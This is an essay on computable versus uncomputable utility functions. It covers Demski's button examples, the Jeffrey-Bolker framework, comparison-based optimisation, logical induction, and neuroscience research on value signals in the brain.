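Demski treats worlds as infinite bit-strings. In that setting, the theorem and its converse together imply that an agent with orderly preferences over all lotteries on worlds has a computable utility function exactly when its preferences are computable in this sense. An agent that can make all of these comparisons therefore gains nothing by comparing instead of evaluating.

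Under the procrastination utility, a world with a push has utility 1 and a world without one has utility 0. An agent that sees a push can confirm that its world is better than a 1/3 chance of the best outcome. In the all-zero world, where no push ever happens, the agent would have to confirm that a 2/3 chance of the best outcome is better than its world. No procedure can do this reliably, because a push could still follow any finite number of zeros.

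The theorem's continuity condition already excludes the procrastination utility, as do its requirements on what a program can list. An advocate of computable utility therefore can't use the theorem to show that an agent with a discontinuous preference is confused or impossible. The theorem also applies only to lotteries with known chances, so it doesn't cover bets on elections or the stock market. Leonard Savage's theorem covers such bets, and Lopez-Wild names a computable version of it as a question for future work.

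### Comparing plans instead of worlds

The general in the example compares plans whose outcomes he doesn't know, such as holding the bridge or attacking the hill, rather than complete worlds. But we can apply the same procedure to plans. Suppose victory has utility 1 and defeat has utility 0, and we ask him whether he would rather hold the bridge or accept a lottery with a 1/3 chance of victory. If he can reliably answer twelve rounds of such questions, we will know his chance of victory to within 0.01, which he supposedly couldn't evaluate.

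Presumably he can't answer them. He may be sure that holding the bridge is better than giving it up, yet have no idea whether to exchange the war for the toss of a coin. The reader's examples are persuasive because they only compare options that differ in some small and familiar way.

Even if the general could answer every question, the procedure would give him a number for each plan, not for each world. A program may be able to compute the value of every plan an agent has, even if no program can compute U in every world. Suppose an agent wants the button pushed on some day and has only two plans, to push it now or to destroy it before anyone can push it. The first plan is certain to give utility 1 and the second 0, so the agent can compare them with any lottery. Reliable comparison therefore amounts to evaluation, but only of the things the agent can compare.

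### Which comparisons the agent must give up

An agent can avoid evaluating its options altogether only if its comparisons are incomplete, unreliable or don't form a consistent order. Each of these faults has different disadvantages, but human comparisons often have all three, so the reply still describes people well.

Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. According to Lopez-Wild, some critics of the standard theorems think that requiring preferences between all possible gambles is too demanding, and others think that some options can't be compared. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in London and a job in Paris. Adding $500 a year to the Paris salary still doesn't give her a preference between the two, although she prefers the better-paid Paris job to the same job without the $500. If she accepts any swap that isn't for something worse, she may trade the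 better-paid Paris job for the London job, and then the London job for the Paris job without the $500. The two swaps leave her worse off, though neither went against her preferences.

She can prevent this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse than it. People disagree about whether an agent should need such a rule. One commenter on *there are no coherence theorems*, a post on an effective altruism forum, finds completeness quite reasonable and calls the post's argument weak. Even if completeness is a sound ideal, the general doesn't rank the war against a coin toss, so it doesn't follow that he has a value to compute.

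Unreliable comparisons help the reply only if the errors are systematic. Suppose the chance that an agent picks A over B depends on their utilities in the following way, which is a common assumption in statistics:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

If A is better than B by 1 unit, the agent picks it about 73% of the time, and if A is better by 2 units, about 88%. An observer can work out how far apart A and B are by offering the same choice many times and counting how often the agent picks each. An agent that never made a mistake would reveal only their order. Random errors therefore make values easier to recover from plain choices, without lotteries.

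Repetition doesn't remove systematic errors, however. If the owner always favours the option that raises this month's sales, the utility function we can recover from her choices will be one for monthly sales instead of long-run profit. She may still want long-run profit, and that may be uncomputable. But she is then choosing by a computable substitute, as in the earlier suggestion that a brain might only approximate a person's real utility function.

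Comparisons can also be disorderly. Suppose the owner compares suppliers two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three points:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | X | Y | Z |
| Quality | Y | Z | X |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on price and speed, Y beats Z on price and quality, and Z beats X on quality and speed. No assignment of numbers can reproduce these preferences, because X would need a higher number than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. She has avoided evaluating the suppliers individually, but whichever one she chooses, she prefers another one by her own rule. If she looks at them one after another and keeps the winner each time, her choice depends on which two she compares first.

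### Searching with comparisons alone

Many algorithms find good options from comparisons alone, without receiving a score. The earlier baker could use one if her customers told her only which of two loaves they preferred. Suppose she knows that the best temperature is between 180 °C and 240 °C and that loaves get steadily worse on either side of it. She bakes one loaf at 200 °C and one at 220 °C. The best temperature is 205 °C, though she doesn't know this yet, and her customers prefer the first loaf. She can therefore rule out everything above 220 °C. Next she compares two temperatures that divide the remaining 40 degrees into thirds. Each comparison removes a third of the remaining interval, so after eleven she knows the best temperature to within one degree.

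She now knows how to bake the best loaf, but not how good it is. Every step of the search would have been the same whether her customers would rate it 100 out of 100 or only 3. This is the reverse of the earlier results about optimisers, where a program could compute the best value but not an option that attains it.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, study searches like this over many quantities. Their algorithm picks one quantity at random, uses comparisons to find a good setting for it, and then picks again. They assume that the function has a single optimum and that its curvature around that optimum stays within fixed limits. They allow comparisons to give wrong answers, as long as the right answer is always more likely than the wrong one, and they let this advantage shrink as the two options get closer in value.

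The algorithm handles errors by repeating a comparison until one answer is clearly ahead. If each answer is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 answers is right about 85% of the time. If each is right only 51% of the time, reaching the same confidence takes about 100 times as many answers. This makes the last stage of a search slow, because the options near the best one are almost tied.

Jamieson and colleagues show that for this class of functions, an optimiser that receives only comparisons improves at essentially the same rate as one that receives noisy scores. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many queries with noisy scores or the corresponding comparisons, but only about ten times as many with noisy slopes. So when scores are noisy, an agent may lose little by having comparisons instead.

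An optimiser that knows little about U still has to search extensively when it uses comparisons, though. Exact scores would let it work out any comparison, so comparisons can't give it more information than scores would. If it knows only a limit on how steep the function is, it needs about as many comparisons as the earlier calculation required scores, to within a factor of two. The baker needed only eleven because she knew there was a single peak.

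When options have no useful arrangement in space, the task is called the dueling bandits problem, which Yue, Broder, Kleinberg and colleagues (2012) analyse in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. For example, a company choosing among several methods of ranking web pages can mix the results of two methods on one page and see which method's results attract more clicks. This shows which method is better for that user, but not how good either is. In each round the algorithm picks two options and observes which one wins, and its penalty depends on how often the best option would have beaten the two it picked.

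Their algorithm compares one option, the champion, with all the others. It drops any option that is almost certainly worse than the champion, and replaces the champion when another is almost certainly better. With K options, T rounds and a margin ε between the best option and the second best, the total penalty grows in proportion to (K/ε) × log T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it. No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

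The guarantee requires fairly orderly comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, A must beat C between 65% and 75% of the time. Preferences like the owner's among suppliers violate this, because there C would usually beat A. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann, Schapire and colleagues (2015) replace the best option with a random mixture that wins at least half the time, on average, against each option. Such a mixture always exists. If three suppliers beat each other in a circle by equal margins, the mixture chooses each with probability 1/3.

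*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai, Damianou and colleagues, 2017) develops a method for cases where each comparison takes a lot of time, effort or money. The method assumes that a hidden function gives each option a value, and that the chance of one option beating another depends on the difference between their values, as in the formula above. It keeps a statistical model of how each possible comparison would turn out and picks the pair expected to reveal the most about the best option. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works out which hidden functions are still plausible given the answers so far, and proves an upper bound on the total loss.

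Such an optimiser receives no values but estimates them, which the baker's search over temperatures does not do. *Dueling Convex Optimization* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) shows that the baker's simpler approach can also handle many quantities. The optimiser compares a small step from its current option in a random direction with a small step in the opposite direction, and moves towards whichever is preferred. On average, these moves point straight uphill, although the optimiser gets no measure of how steep the hill is. So the process that chooses doesn't need a utility function, even an estimated one.

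All of these methods assume that somebody else can judge the options and will give an answer. The answers must favour the better option more often than not, or at least follow some stable pattern. A baker's customers meet these conditions because they can taste both loaves. The general has nobody to ask, since only one of his plans will be carried out, and a war game replaces the real war with an umpire's judgement. The problem is harder still for an agent that wants the button pushed at some point. If it asks for a comparison of two worlds where the button has not yet been pushed, whoever answers must either guess or wait for a push that may never come.

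## Expected values of events instead of utilities of worlds

The general's plans are events rather than worlds. Whether "We hold the bridge" is true or false, nearly everything else is left open. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes assigning expected values directly to such events. He draws on a framework that Jeffrey published in 1965. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the framework's main theorem.

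### The Jeffrey-Bolker framework

The framework starts with an algebra of events, so if it contains A and B, it also contains "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Events can concern quarks, tables or the agent's own next action. Jeffrey and Bolker take events as basic, whereas standard probability theory defines an event as a set of worlds. A world would be an event so detailed that it settled whether every other event occurs, and Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms exclude such events. The agent can always divide an event further, for example by specifying whether it rains in Lima. Demski finds this realistic, because someone imagining a situation can always add another fact.

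Every event except the impossible one has a positive probability P and a desirability V, which measures how good it would be to learn that the event is true. For any events E and A, where A may or may not accompany E, these must satisfy the averaging rule:

V(E) = [V(E and A) × P(E and A) + V(E and not-A) × P(E and not-A)] / P(E)

Suppose a family has a 0.1 chance of a picnic in the rain, with desirability 2, and a 0.3 chance of a dry picnic, with desirability 10. The desirability of a picnic is then (2 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3)/0.4 = 8.

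If we had a utility function on worlds, V(E) would be its average over the worlds where E is true, and the averaging rule would follow. So any ordinary probability function and utility function give us desirabilities of this kind. Demski has heard that one can also go from desirabilities back to a utility function, but only by a method that doesn't show how to construct it. As far as he knows, an agent could therefore have computable desirabilities even if no computable utility function on worlds matches them.

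Bolker's theorem derives both P and V from the agent's preferences between events. The preferences must be complete and transitive, the algebra must be rich enough, and three further conditions must hold:

- **Averaging.** As Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, puts it, if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as either.
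- **Impartiality.** A test of whether two equally good, incompatible events are equally probable must give the same result whichever third event we use for it. Suppose A and B both have desirability 4, and C has desirability 0 and probability 0.1. If A has probability 0.3, "A or C" is worth 3. If B has probability 0.1, "B or C" is worth only 2. The agent's preference for "A or C" reveals that A is more probable.
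- **Continuity.** Suppose a sequence of ever wider events approaches a limit, and the agent ranks this limit strictly between two other events. All the events far enough along the sequence must then rank between those two as well.

The theorem then implies that there are a P and a V that satisfy the averaging rule and for which the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when V(A) is at least V(B). We can also skip the theorem and adopt the averaging rule along with the usual rules of probability. This is enough for calculating, and it places fewer requirements on the algebra.

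### The comparison with Savage

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) compares this framework with Leonard Savage's, which is more common in economics. Savage separates states of the world, which the agent doesn't control, from consequences, which it cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the agent has to rank every possible act. With ten states and ten consequences, there are 10^10 acts. Many are absurd, such as an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't.

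Herrmann and colleagues want a theory that includes every proposition the agent can consider and nothing the agent thinks impossible. Savage's framework does neither, since it gives the agent no probabilities for its own acts and includes possibilities the agent rules out. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, "I will push the button today" is an event with a probability, like any other, and the agent can leave out the alien attack.

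A commenter replied that one can extend Savage's states and acts to cover beliefs about oneself. Another pointed out that an event can have probability zero and still be possible, as when a physical constant takes one exact value out of a continuum. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework cannot represent such an event. Both points are fair, but Savage's framework still requires an agent to rank absurd acts, which is a serious burden if its computing power is limited.

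Jeffrey's framework is compatible with different decision rules. His own rule was to choose the act with the highest desirability, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. Suppose a gene makes people both drink coffee and fall ill, but coffee itself is harmless. Drinking coffee is then evidence of illness, so it has a low desirability, though avoiding it wouldn't prevent the illness. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, so it doesn't count the illness against drinking coffee. James Joyce, a leading defender of the causal theory, also uses Jeffrey's framework, although one reader suspected that it builds in the evidential rule.

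### The button

Demski applies this approach to the procrastination utility, which is 10 if there is ever a push and −10 if there isn't. Suppose the agent assigns probability 2^(−(t+1)) to a push on day t, starting from day 1. These probabilities add up to 1/2, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that there is never a push.

After n days without a push, the remaining days have a total probability of 2^(−(n+1)), so the chance of an eventual push is

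2^(−(n+1)) / (2^(−(n+1)) + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2^n).

| Days without a push | Chance of an eventual push | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

The averaging rule gives the same results. The event "no push on day 1" consists of a later push, with probability 1/4, and no push at all, with probability 1/2. Its desirability is (10 × 1/4 − 10 × 1/2)/(3/4), or about −3.3.

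A program can compute every row of this table, but no program can compute U, because none can recognise the world without a push. The agent can also tell that it should push immediately, because pushing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth less if there is any chance that it will never push.

Like the earlier case of the $100 bill, this is a counterexample to the premise that an agent must obtain the values of U to use it. But the calculation is an ordinary conditional expectation, and it would be the same if events were defined as sets of worlds. Demski grants this. He later explained that he had combined three points to sharpen the contrast: beliefs can be about events, desirabilities can be too, and an uncomputable utility function on worlds seems less strange if we only derive it from the desirabilities. The example mainly supports the last point, and it does so only if the agent's expectations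 are computable.

### A random program pushes the button

Vanessa Kosoy doubts that they often will be. She keeps the procrastination utility but changes the prior. Under her prior, someone generates a random program at the beginning of time by tossing a fair coin for each bit, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A device then pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps.

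The agent can compute the chance of a push on any given day n. A program can read at most n bits in n steps, so the agent can try every sequence of n coin tosses and count how many make the program halt at step n. But the chance that a push ever happens is the chance that a random program ever halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and no program can compute Ω to arbitrary precision.

To see why, suppose we learned that Ω was above 0.625 and below 0.75. We could run all programs side by side until those that had halted had a total probability of at least 0.625. Any three-bit program that hadn't halted by then never would, because its probability of 1/8 would raise the total to at least 0.75. A more accurate value of Ω would let us work out which longer programs halt in the same way, so a program that computed Ω to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem.

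The expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. It remains uncomputable however long the agent waits. The agent can compute s, the chance of a push in the first n days, but after n days without a push, the chance of a later one is (Ω − s)/(1 − s), which is uncomputable because Ω is.

An agent that can push the button itself should still do so, whatever Ω is. But if it must choose between relying on the device and accepting a guaranteed payoff of 3, it needs to know whether Ω is above 0.65.

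Kosoy's example shows that replacing worlds with events doesn't guarantee computable expectations, even if the agent starts from a computable prior. The example matters less for an agent that needs only rough values, because for any fixed error margin, a program with enough digits of Ω written into it can estimate the expected utility on every day. However, the agent has no general method for finding those digits.

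### Dropping countable additivity

In a reply to a different critic, Demski traces the computational difficulty to countable additivity, a rule of standard probability theory. If two events are incompatible, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this to infinite lists of events, so the probability of a push on some day must equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. No agent can enforce this by checking finitely many of its beliefs, and Demski says the Jeffrey-Bolker framework doesn't require it.

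This gives an answer to Kosoy. Suppose a certain two-bit program obviously runs forever. That program has a probability of 1/4, so the agent knows that Ω is at most 0.75. The agent can keep the correct chance of a push for each separate day and set the chance that a push ever happens at 0.75. The chances for any finite number of days add up to less than 0.75, so no finite sum conflicts with this. If s is the total for the first n days, then after n days without a push the chance of a later one is (0.75 − s)/(1 − s), which the agent can compute.

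The drawback is that the agent always remains optimistic about a later push. Suppose Ω is really 0.6. As the days pass, s approaches 0.6, and the agent's chance of a later push falls towards 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 but never below it. With countable additivity, the chance would have fallen to zero. The agent assigns the extra 0.15 to a push that happens on some day, but not on day 1, day 2 or any other day we could name.

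A bookmaker could also take advantage of the agent. He sells it a bet for $0.75 that pays $1 if there is ever a push. He then buys a separate bet from it for each day, which pays $1 if the push comes that day, for $0.60 in total. If a push comes, the agent collects $1 and pays out $1. If none comes, no bet pays out. Either way, the agent loses $0.15. Since the bookmaker needs infinitely many bets, philosophers disagree about whether this shows a fault in the agent. Lopez-Wild (2026) argues in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* that a standard reason for dismissing such arguments is too quick.

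Demski's claim about the framework holds for the averaging rule but needs qualifying for Bolker's full set of conditions. With the same numbers, the desirability of the event "a push within n days, or never" rises towards (6 − 2.5)/0.85, or about 4.1, as n grows. The event "a push on some day, or never" is certain to happen and has desirability 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. An event worth 4.5 would therefore rank above every event in the sequence but below the event they seem to approach, which the continuity condition forbids. The agent can either drop that condition or deny that the sequence approaches "a push on some day, or never", and accept as a real possibility a push that happens on no particular day. Bolker's axioms allow the second option because their events aren't sets of days.

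Weaker additivity is not unique to Jeffrey and Bolker. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* notes that Savage's theorem also yields a probability that is only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events are guaranteed to add up only for finite lists of events.

A result in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026) appears to rule out Demski's reply. Under this result, a computable probability on a countably generated algebra, one built from a list of basic events, must be countably additive. An agent facing Kosoy's device would then need Ω if its probabilities were countably additive, and would have uncomputable probabilities if they were not.

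Lopez-Wild illustrates the proof with a lottery over all the natural numbers in which every finite set has probability 0 and the set of all numbers has probability 1. Suppose a machine receives a set as an endless list of facts: it contains 1, it contains 2, and so on. The machine must print its first estimate of the set's probability after finitely many facts, say m. At that point the set could still be all the natural numbers, with probability 1, or only the numbers from 1 to m, with probability 0, so any estimate is off by at least 1/2 for one of them. The all-zero world poses the same difficulty.

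The proof therefore depends on how the machine receives the event. An agent that thinks in sentences doesn't need an endless list, because "every number" and "every number except 5" are finite texts. Suppose its algebra contains only the finite sets and the sets that leave out finitely many numbers. A program can read a set's description and print 0 if the set is finite and 1 otherwise. This probability is computable but not countably additive. Lopez-Wild himself accepts finite codes as a basis for computability when there are only countably many objects to name.

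Demski's reply concerns propositions in the agent's own language, so the theorem doesn't refute it. The theorem would apply to an agent that needed probabilities for arbitrary infinite sets of days. Bolker's theorem also assumes an algebra with too many events for each to have a finite name, so an agent limited to propositions in its own language can use only part of that algebra.

If an agent's language can express every statement of arithmetic, no program can give all these statements consistent probabilities while treating the usual axioms as certain. One could use such a program to compute a complete and consistent set of answers to arithmetical questions, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent that reasons about programs therefore can't compute probabilities that are consistent everywhere, even if they only have to be finitely additive.

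### Prices that improve over time

For this reason, Demski prefers a version that relies on logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It replaces the requirement of perfect consistency with a market that corrects its mistakes. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so its price, between $0 and $1, serves as the claim's probability. Every day the algorithm sets prices, and traders buy and sell shares. The traders are programs that must run reasonably fast. Another program searches for proofs and gradually settles some of the claims.

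A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. A logical inductor is an algorithm whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. Suppose the market kept pricing both a claim and its negation at $0.40. A trader could buy one share of each every day for $0.80 and be sure of $1, so its profit would grow by $0.20 a day forever. A logical inductor's prices can be wrong in this way for a while, but not indefinitely.

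To set its prices, the algorithm simulates a growing list of traders with limited budgets. It then looks for prices at which the traders together would make almost no profit, however the claims turn out. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change.

The market can also price quantities, including utility. With the procrastination utility, U equals 20 times the value of a share in "there is a push on some day", minus 10. If that share costs $0.20, the price of U should be close to −6, and no one has to compute U for any world. Demski suggests that rewards could pay out gradually to the holders of U shares. Even if the shares never paid anything, they could still settle at a price, as collectors' items do. Traders would profit from inconsistencies between that price and others.

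To choose between actions, the agent could compare bets on what U will be if the agent pulls a lever with bets on what U will be if it doesn't. Such a bet is cancelled if its condition turns out false, so the agent gets feedback only on the action it takes. Demski thinks this feedback may still be enough to learn from under certain assumptions.

Kosoy is not convinced that logical induction solves the problem, and her device shows its limits. Every day's price is computable, so the agent always has a number to act on. If Ω is larger than some fraction, the search for proofs will eventually confirm it. But if Ω is smaller, there may be no proof, in which case a trader who bet that it was smaller would never collect. The market can therefore keep overestimating the chance of a push.

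The same weakness can make an agent procrastinate forever. In the simple example, the agent pushes immediately if it has any doubt about pushing later. Suppose instead that pushing is worth 9 until a program halts and 10 afterwards, while never pushing is still worth −10. The program never halts, but this cannot be proved. The agent plans to wait until it halts and then push. If the market's probability of halting is h, waiting is worth 20h − 10, which is more than 9 if h is above 0.95. The no-exploitation criterion does not force the price below 0.95, so the agent may wait forever and end up with −10.

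Demski calls such a belief perfectly coherent. He compares it to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number but don't contradict the usual axioms of arithmetic. The agent has examined its own reasoning as well as it can and still expects to push one day. He adds that if people built a system that behaved like this, they might object strongly and would need some way to give it feedback.

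Logical induction does prevent some procrastination. Pushing Wyeth and Hutter's button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pushing it is worth 0, so waiting gains less and less. The price of a claim that nobody can disprove can't fall to zero, because a trader could then buy huge numbers of shares while risking very little. If the agent never pushed, the price of the claim that it never pushes would therefore stay above some positive level, such as $0.01. Waiting would then be worth at most 0.99, so after day 100 the agent would do better to push.

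### Keeping a utility function in the agent's own concepts

Kosoy agrees with Demski that utility shouldn't depend on a description of the universe in terms of fundamental physics, since an agent would then have to change what it wanted whenever physicists changed their theory. But she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms propositions or how desirabilities should change with observations. Without these, one can't prove much about how well the agent will do.

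Her alternative is to define the utility function in the agent's own concepts. A doctor who wants her patients to live can have a utility function about patients. Learning about bacteria helps her predict which patients will live, but it doesn't change her utility function. Physics is part of the agent's model of how the things it cares about behave.

Kosoy developed this idea as infra-Bayesian physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of probability distributions instead of the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent has, and it judges each option by the worst of them. For example, if a treatment cures a patient with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, and a cure is worth 1, the treatment is worth 0.4. This lets the agent leave microscopic details open where its concepts don't settle them.

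Demski worried that such an agent would be too cautious. If it assumed the worst about everything its concepts left open, it might fear that any unusual experiment could destroy the world. Kosoy replied that the agent isn't completely uncertain about the details, because it also considers more specific hypotheses and learns which fit. She acknowledged a drawback, which she calls the monotonicity principle. Roughly, an agent of this type can never prefer that a computation not be run, so it couldn't want to prevent a simulation of someone suffering.

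This approach handles the dependence on physics without giving up utility functions, so the dependence alone is no reason to adopt Demski's view. It doesn't make the procrastination utility computable, because "a push on some day" is already stated in the agent's concepts. For that case, Kosoy relies on her separate view that discontinuous utility functions are poorly motivated.

They also disagree about whether a person's concepts ever stop changing. Demski imagines someone who sees the world partly as an economist and partly as a hippie, and tries to reconcile what each perspective values. The two perspectives are about different things, so the person can't just average them. The person might never finish reconciling them, and then there would be no final list of concepts for a utility function to use. Kosoy sees no reason for a theory of ideal agents to cover this. She would describe such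 a person as having preferences that change over time, and would have a machine learn how they change.

### Do people separate outcomes from probabilities?

One reader found the Jeffrey-Bolker framework a poor description of how people judge actions. When he considers an action, he thinks about what might happen, how likely each outcome is and how good it would be, and then combines these judgements. His estimates are rough, but they look more like probabilities and utilities than like a single value for the action. Another reader reported the opposite: when deciding whether to play a video game, work or practise the piano, he tries to picture each activity accurately and doesn't notice himself then scoring the picture.

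Demski answered that an outcome in Savage's sense must include everything the agent cares about, so evaluating an outcome means imagining an extremely detailed scenario. The first reader replied that we can reason about a range of outcomes without imagining each one, just as we can understand a bell curve without considering every number on it.

Savage suggested applying his theory to "small worlds", such as a decision about whether to break another egg into an omelette, where the cook considers only whether the egg is good or rotten. If she then remembers that a guest is allergic to eggs, she needs to extend the small world while keeping her judgements consistent. The averaging rule lets her do this. She can divide "I break the egg" into cases, estimate how likely and how good each case is, and divide any case again if it seems too crude. The framework therefore allows the first reader's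 method, but never requires him to reach a complete outcome.

It does make the separation harder to infer from preferences. In the button example, the agent initially gives an eventual push a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of 10, and gives no push a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of −10. Suppose the probabilities were instead 3/4 and 1/4, and the desirabilities about 6.7 and −20. If we adjust the probability of each day's push in proportion, every event built from these possibilities keeps its place in the ranking. For example, the desirability of "No push on day 1" changes from −3.3 to −4, but remains below the average of 0 and above the desirability of never pushing.

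An observer who knew only the agent's preferences between events couldn't tell which description was right. Herrmann and colleagues note in the discussion of their post that one can remove the ambiguity by assuming unbounded desirabilities or by adding direct judgements about which events are more likely. The first reader says he makes such judgements, so we could recover his probabilities by asking him for these as well as his preferences.

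## Whether the brain contains a utility module

Demski asked how a brain could implement an uncomputable utility function as an actual module. The question presupposes that a brain could contain a module for a computable one. Neuroscientists have looked for something like this since the late 1990s, often by recording brain activity in monkeys as they choose between drinks.

### What would count as one

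A utility module would be a distinct part of the brain that computes how good an option is and passes the result to the process that chooses. To show that a brain has one, we would need to find a signal that meets four conditions:

1. It puts different goods, such as juice, money and rest, on one scale.
2. It represents how much the agent wants an outcome separately from how likely the agent thinks the outcome is.
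3. The process that chooses uses it as an input.
4. Altering the signal changes the agent's choices in a predictable direction.

The requirement that a utility module be separate from beliefs is stricter than what most neuroscientists have in mind. The glossary in *Representations of Value in the Brain* defines value as a combination of a reward's size, its probability, its delay and the effort needed to get it. A signal of value in this sense is closer to an expected utility, or to the desirability of an event in Jeffrey's framework, than to a utility. A brain could therefore contain many value signals without containing a utility module.

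Other signals are also easy to mistake for value. An animal that expects a large reward pays more attention, moves faster and becomes more aroused, so neurons involved in any of these will fire more when value is high. O'Doherty adds in *The problem with value* that a neuron may respond to which outcome is coming rather than to how good it is.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, studied 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. A monkey saw symbols on a screen representing different amounts of two juices, and chose between them by moving its eyes. Its choices revealed an exchange rate between the juices. In one session, a drop of juice A was worth about 4.1 drops of juice B, so the monkey would usually take one drop of A over three of B, but five drops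 of B over one of A.

The exchange rate between the juices makes it possible to test whether a cell responds to quantity or to value. Two drops of juice A are worth 8.2 drops of juice B, so a cell that responds to value should respond about equally to offers of two drops of A and eight drops of B, while a cell that responds to quantity should respond very differently. Some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third type responded to which juice it chose, regardless of the amount. The cells' responses did not depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes, which suggests that the monkey was choosing between goods and not between movements.

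In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) then varied which juices were available together. The cells' responses to a juice did not depend on the alternative, as we would expect if each juice had its own value. Other experiments, reviewed in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, found orbitofrontal neurons that respond to an odour predicting a certain juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odour still predicts the same juice, so the change must be related to how much the animal wants it.

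These are good candidates for a value signal, but an exchange rate between two juices is much less than a scale for all goods. The monkeys also knew exactly what they would get, so the experiments can't show whether the signal is separate from beliefs about probability.

### Changing choices with an electric current

In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory passed small currents through the orbitofrontal cortex to test whether these cells influence choices. The cells for the two juices are mixed together, so a current excites both groups, and the effects might cancel out.

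The experimenters worked around this problem by using a known property of the cells. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how a cell spreads its firing over the range of values on offer, so the same increase in firing represents more value when the range is wide. Suppose the cells in each group fire up to 20 extra spikes per second, and offers of A range over 10 units of value while offers of B range over 5. Two extra spikes per second then represent 1 unit of A but only half a unit of B. A current that adds two spikes per second in both groups should make A look half a unit better relative to B.

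Over 96 sessions with two monkeys, a current of 50 microamperes shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range, and the shift tended to be larger when the ranges differed more. The effect remained in a subset of 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, which suggests that the current wasn't just confusing them into falling back on the juice they usually chose. In another experiment, the monkeys saw the offers one after the other. A current of 100 microamperes or more during one offer pushed them towards the other offer and made their choices more erratic.

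This is the best evidence that altering a value signal alters choices. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that he thinks people use the same circuit to choose from a menu, pick investments and probably decide whom to marry. The experiments tested choices between juices, so they support his view only to the extent that these other decisions work the same way.

A later study from the same line of work, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), complicates the idea of a module. Weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between two offers without changing the value of either. If the same patch of cortex both values the offers and compares them, there may be no boundary between a module that computes values and the process that uses them.

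Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results on whether the orbitofrontal cortex is necessary for economic choice. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part of the region in rats. They had earlier switched off the outer part, and in both cases the rats chose between goods as before. The method worked, since it disrupted a task in which the rats had to do more and more work for each reward. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the outer part in mice, the animals' exchange rates between juices changed erratically. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both a part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a part of the striatum,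 a structure deep in the brain, and that activity in the two was very similar.

An earlier review, *Does the orbitofrontal cortex signal value?* (2011), offers a possible explanation. Animals can often make simple choices without this region, but they need it to use information about a specific outcome, for instance that a lever gives the food they have just eaten too much of. So the region may mainly represent what will happen, and value may be only part of that.

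Nobody knows where the brain computes the values of offers. The gustatory cortex, which processes taste, is an obvious candidate when the goods are drinks. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports recordings from this area in monkeys choosing between juices. Neurons there represented the flavour, quantity and value of the juice the monkey chose. These signals depend on the choice, so they can't be the input to it.

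### Brain imaging in people

Human studies mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 such studies with 3,857 participants. For each point in the brain, they calculated the percentage of studies that reported an effect within 10 millimetres of it. This measures how consistently researchers find an effect in the same place, not how large the effect is.

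Researchers looking for a value signal in the brain had to separate value from arousal. A region that responds strongly to anything important will respond to both a large win and a large loss, which gives a U-shaped pattern. In an experiment with only wins, it is indistinguishable from a region that tracks value. Several regions, including the anterior insula and the thalamus, showed a mixture of positive and negative effects that would fit the U-shaped pattern. Activity mostly rose with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobe near the midline, and in the front of the ventral striatum. It did so for money and for basic rewards such as juice, both when people faced a decision and when they received an outcome.

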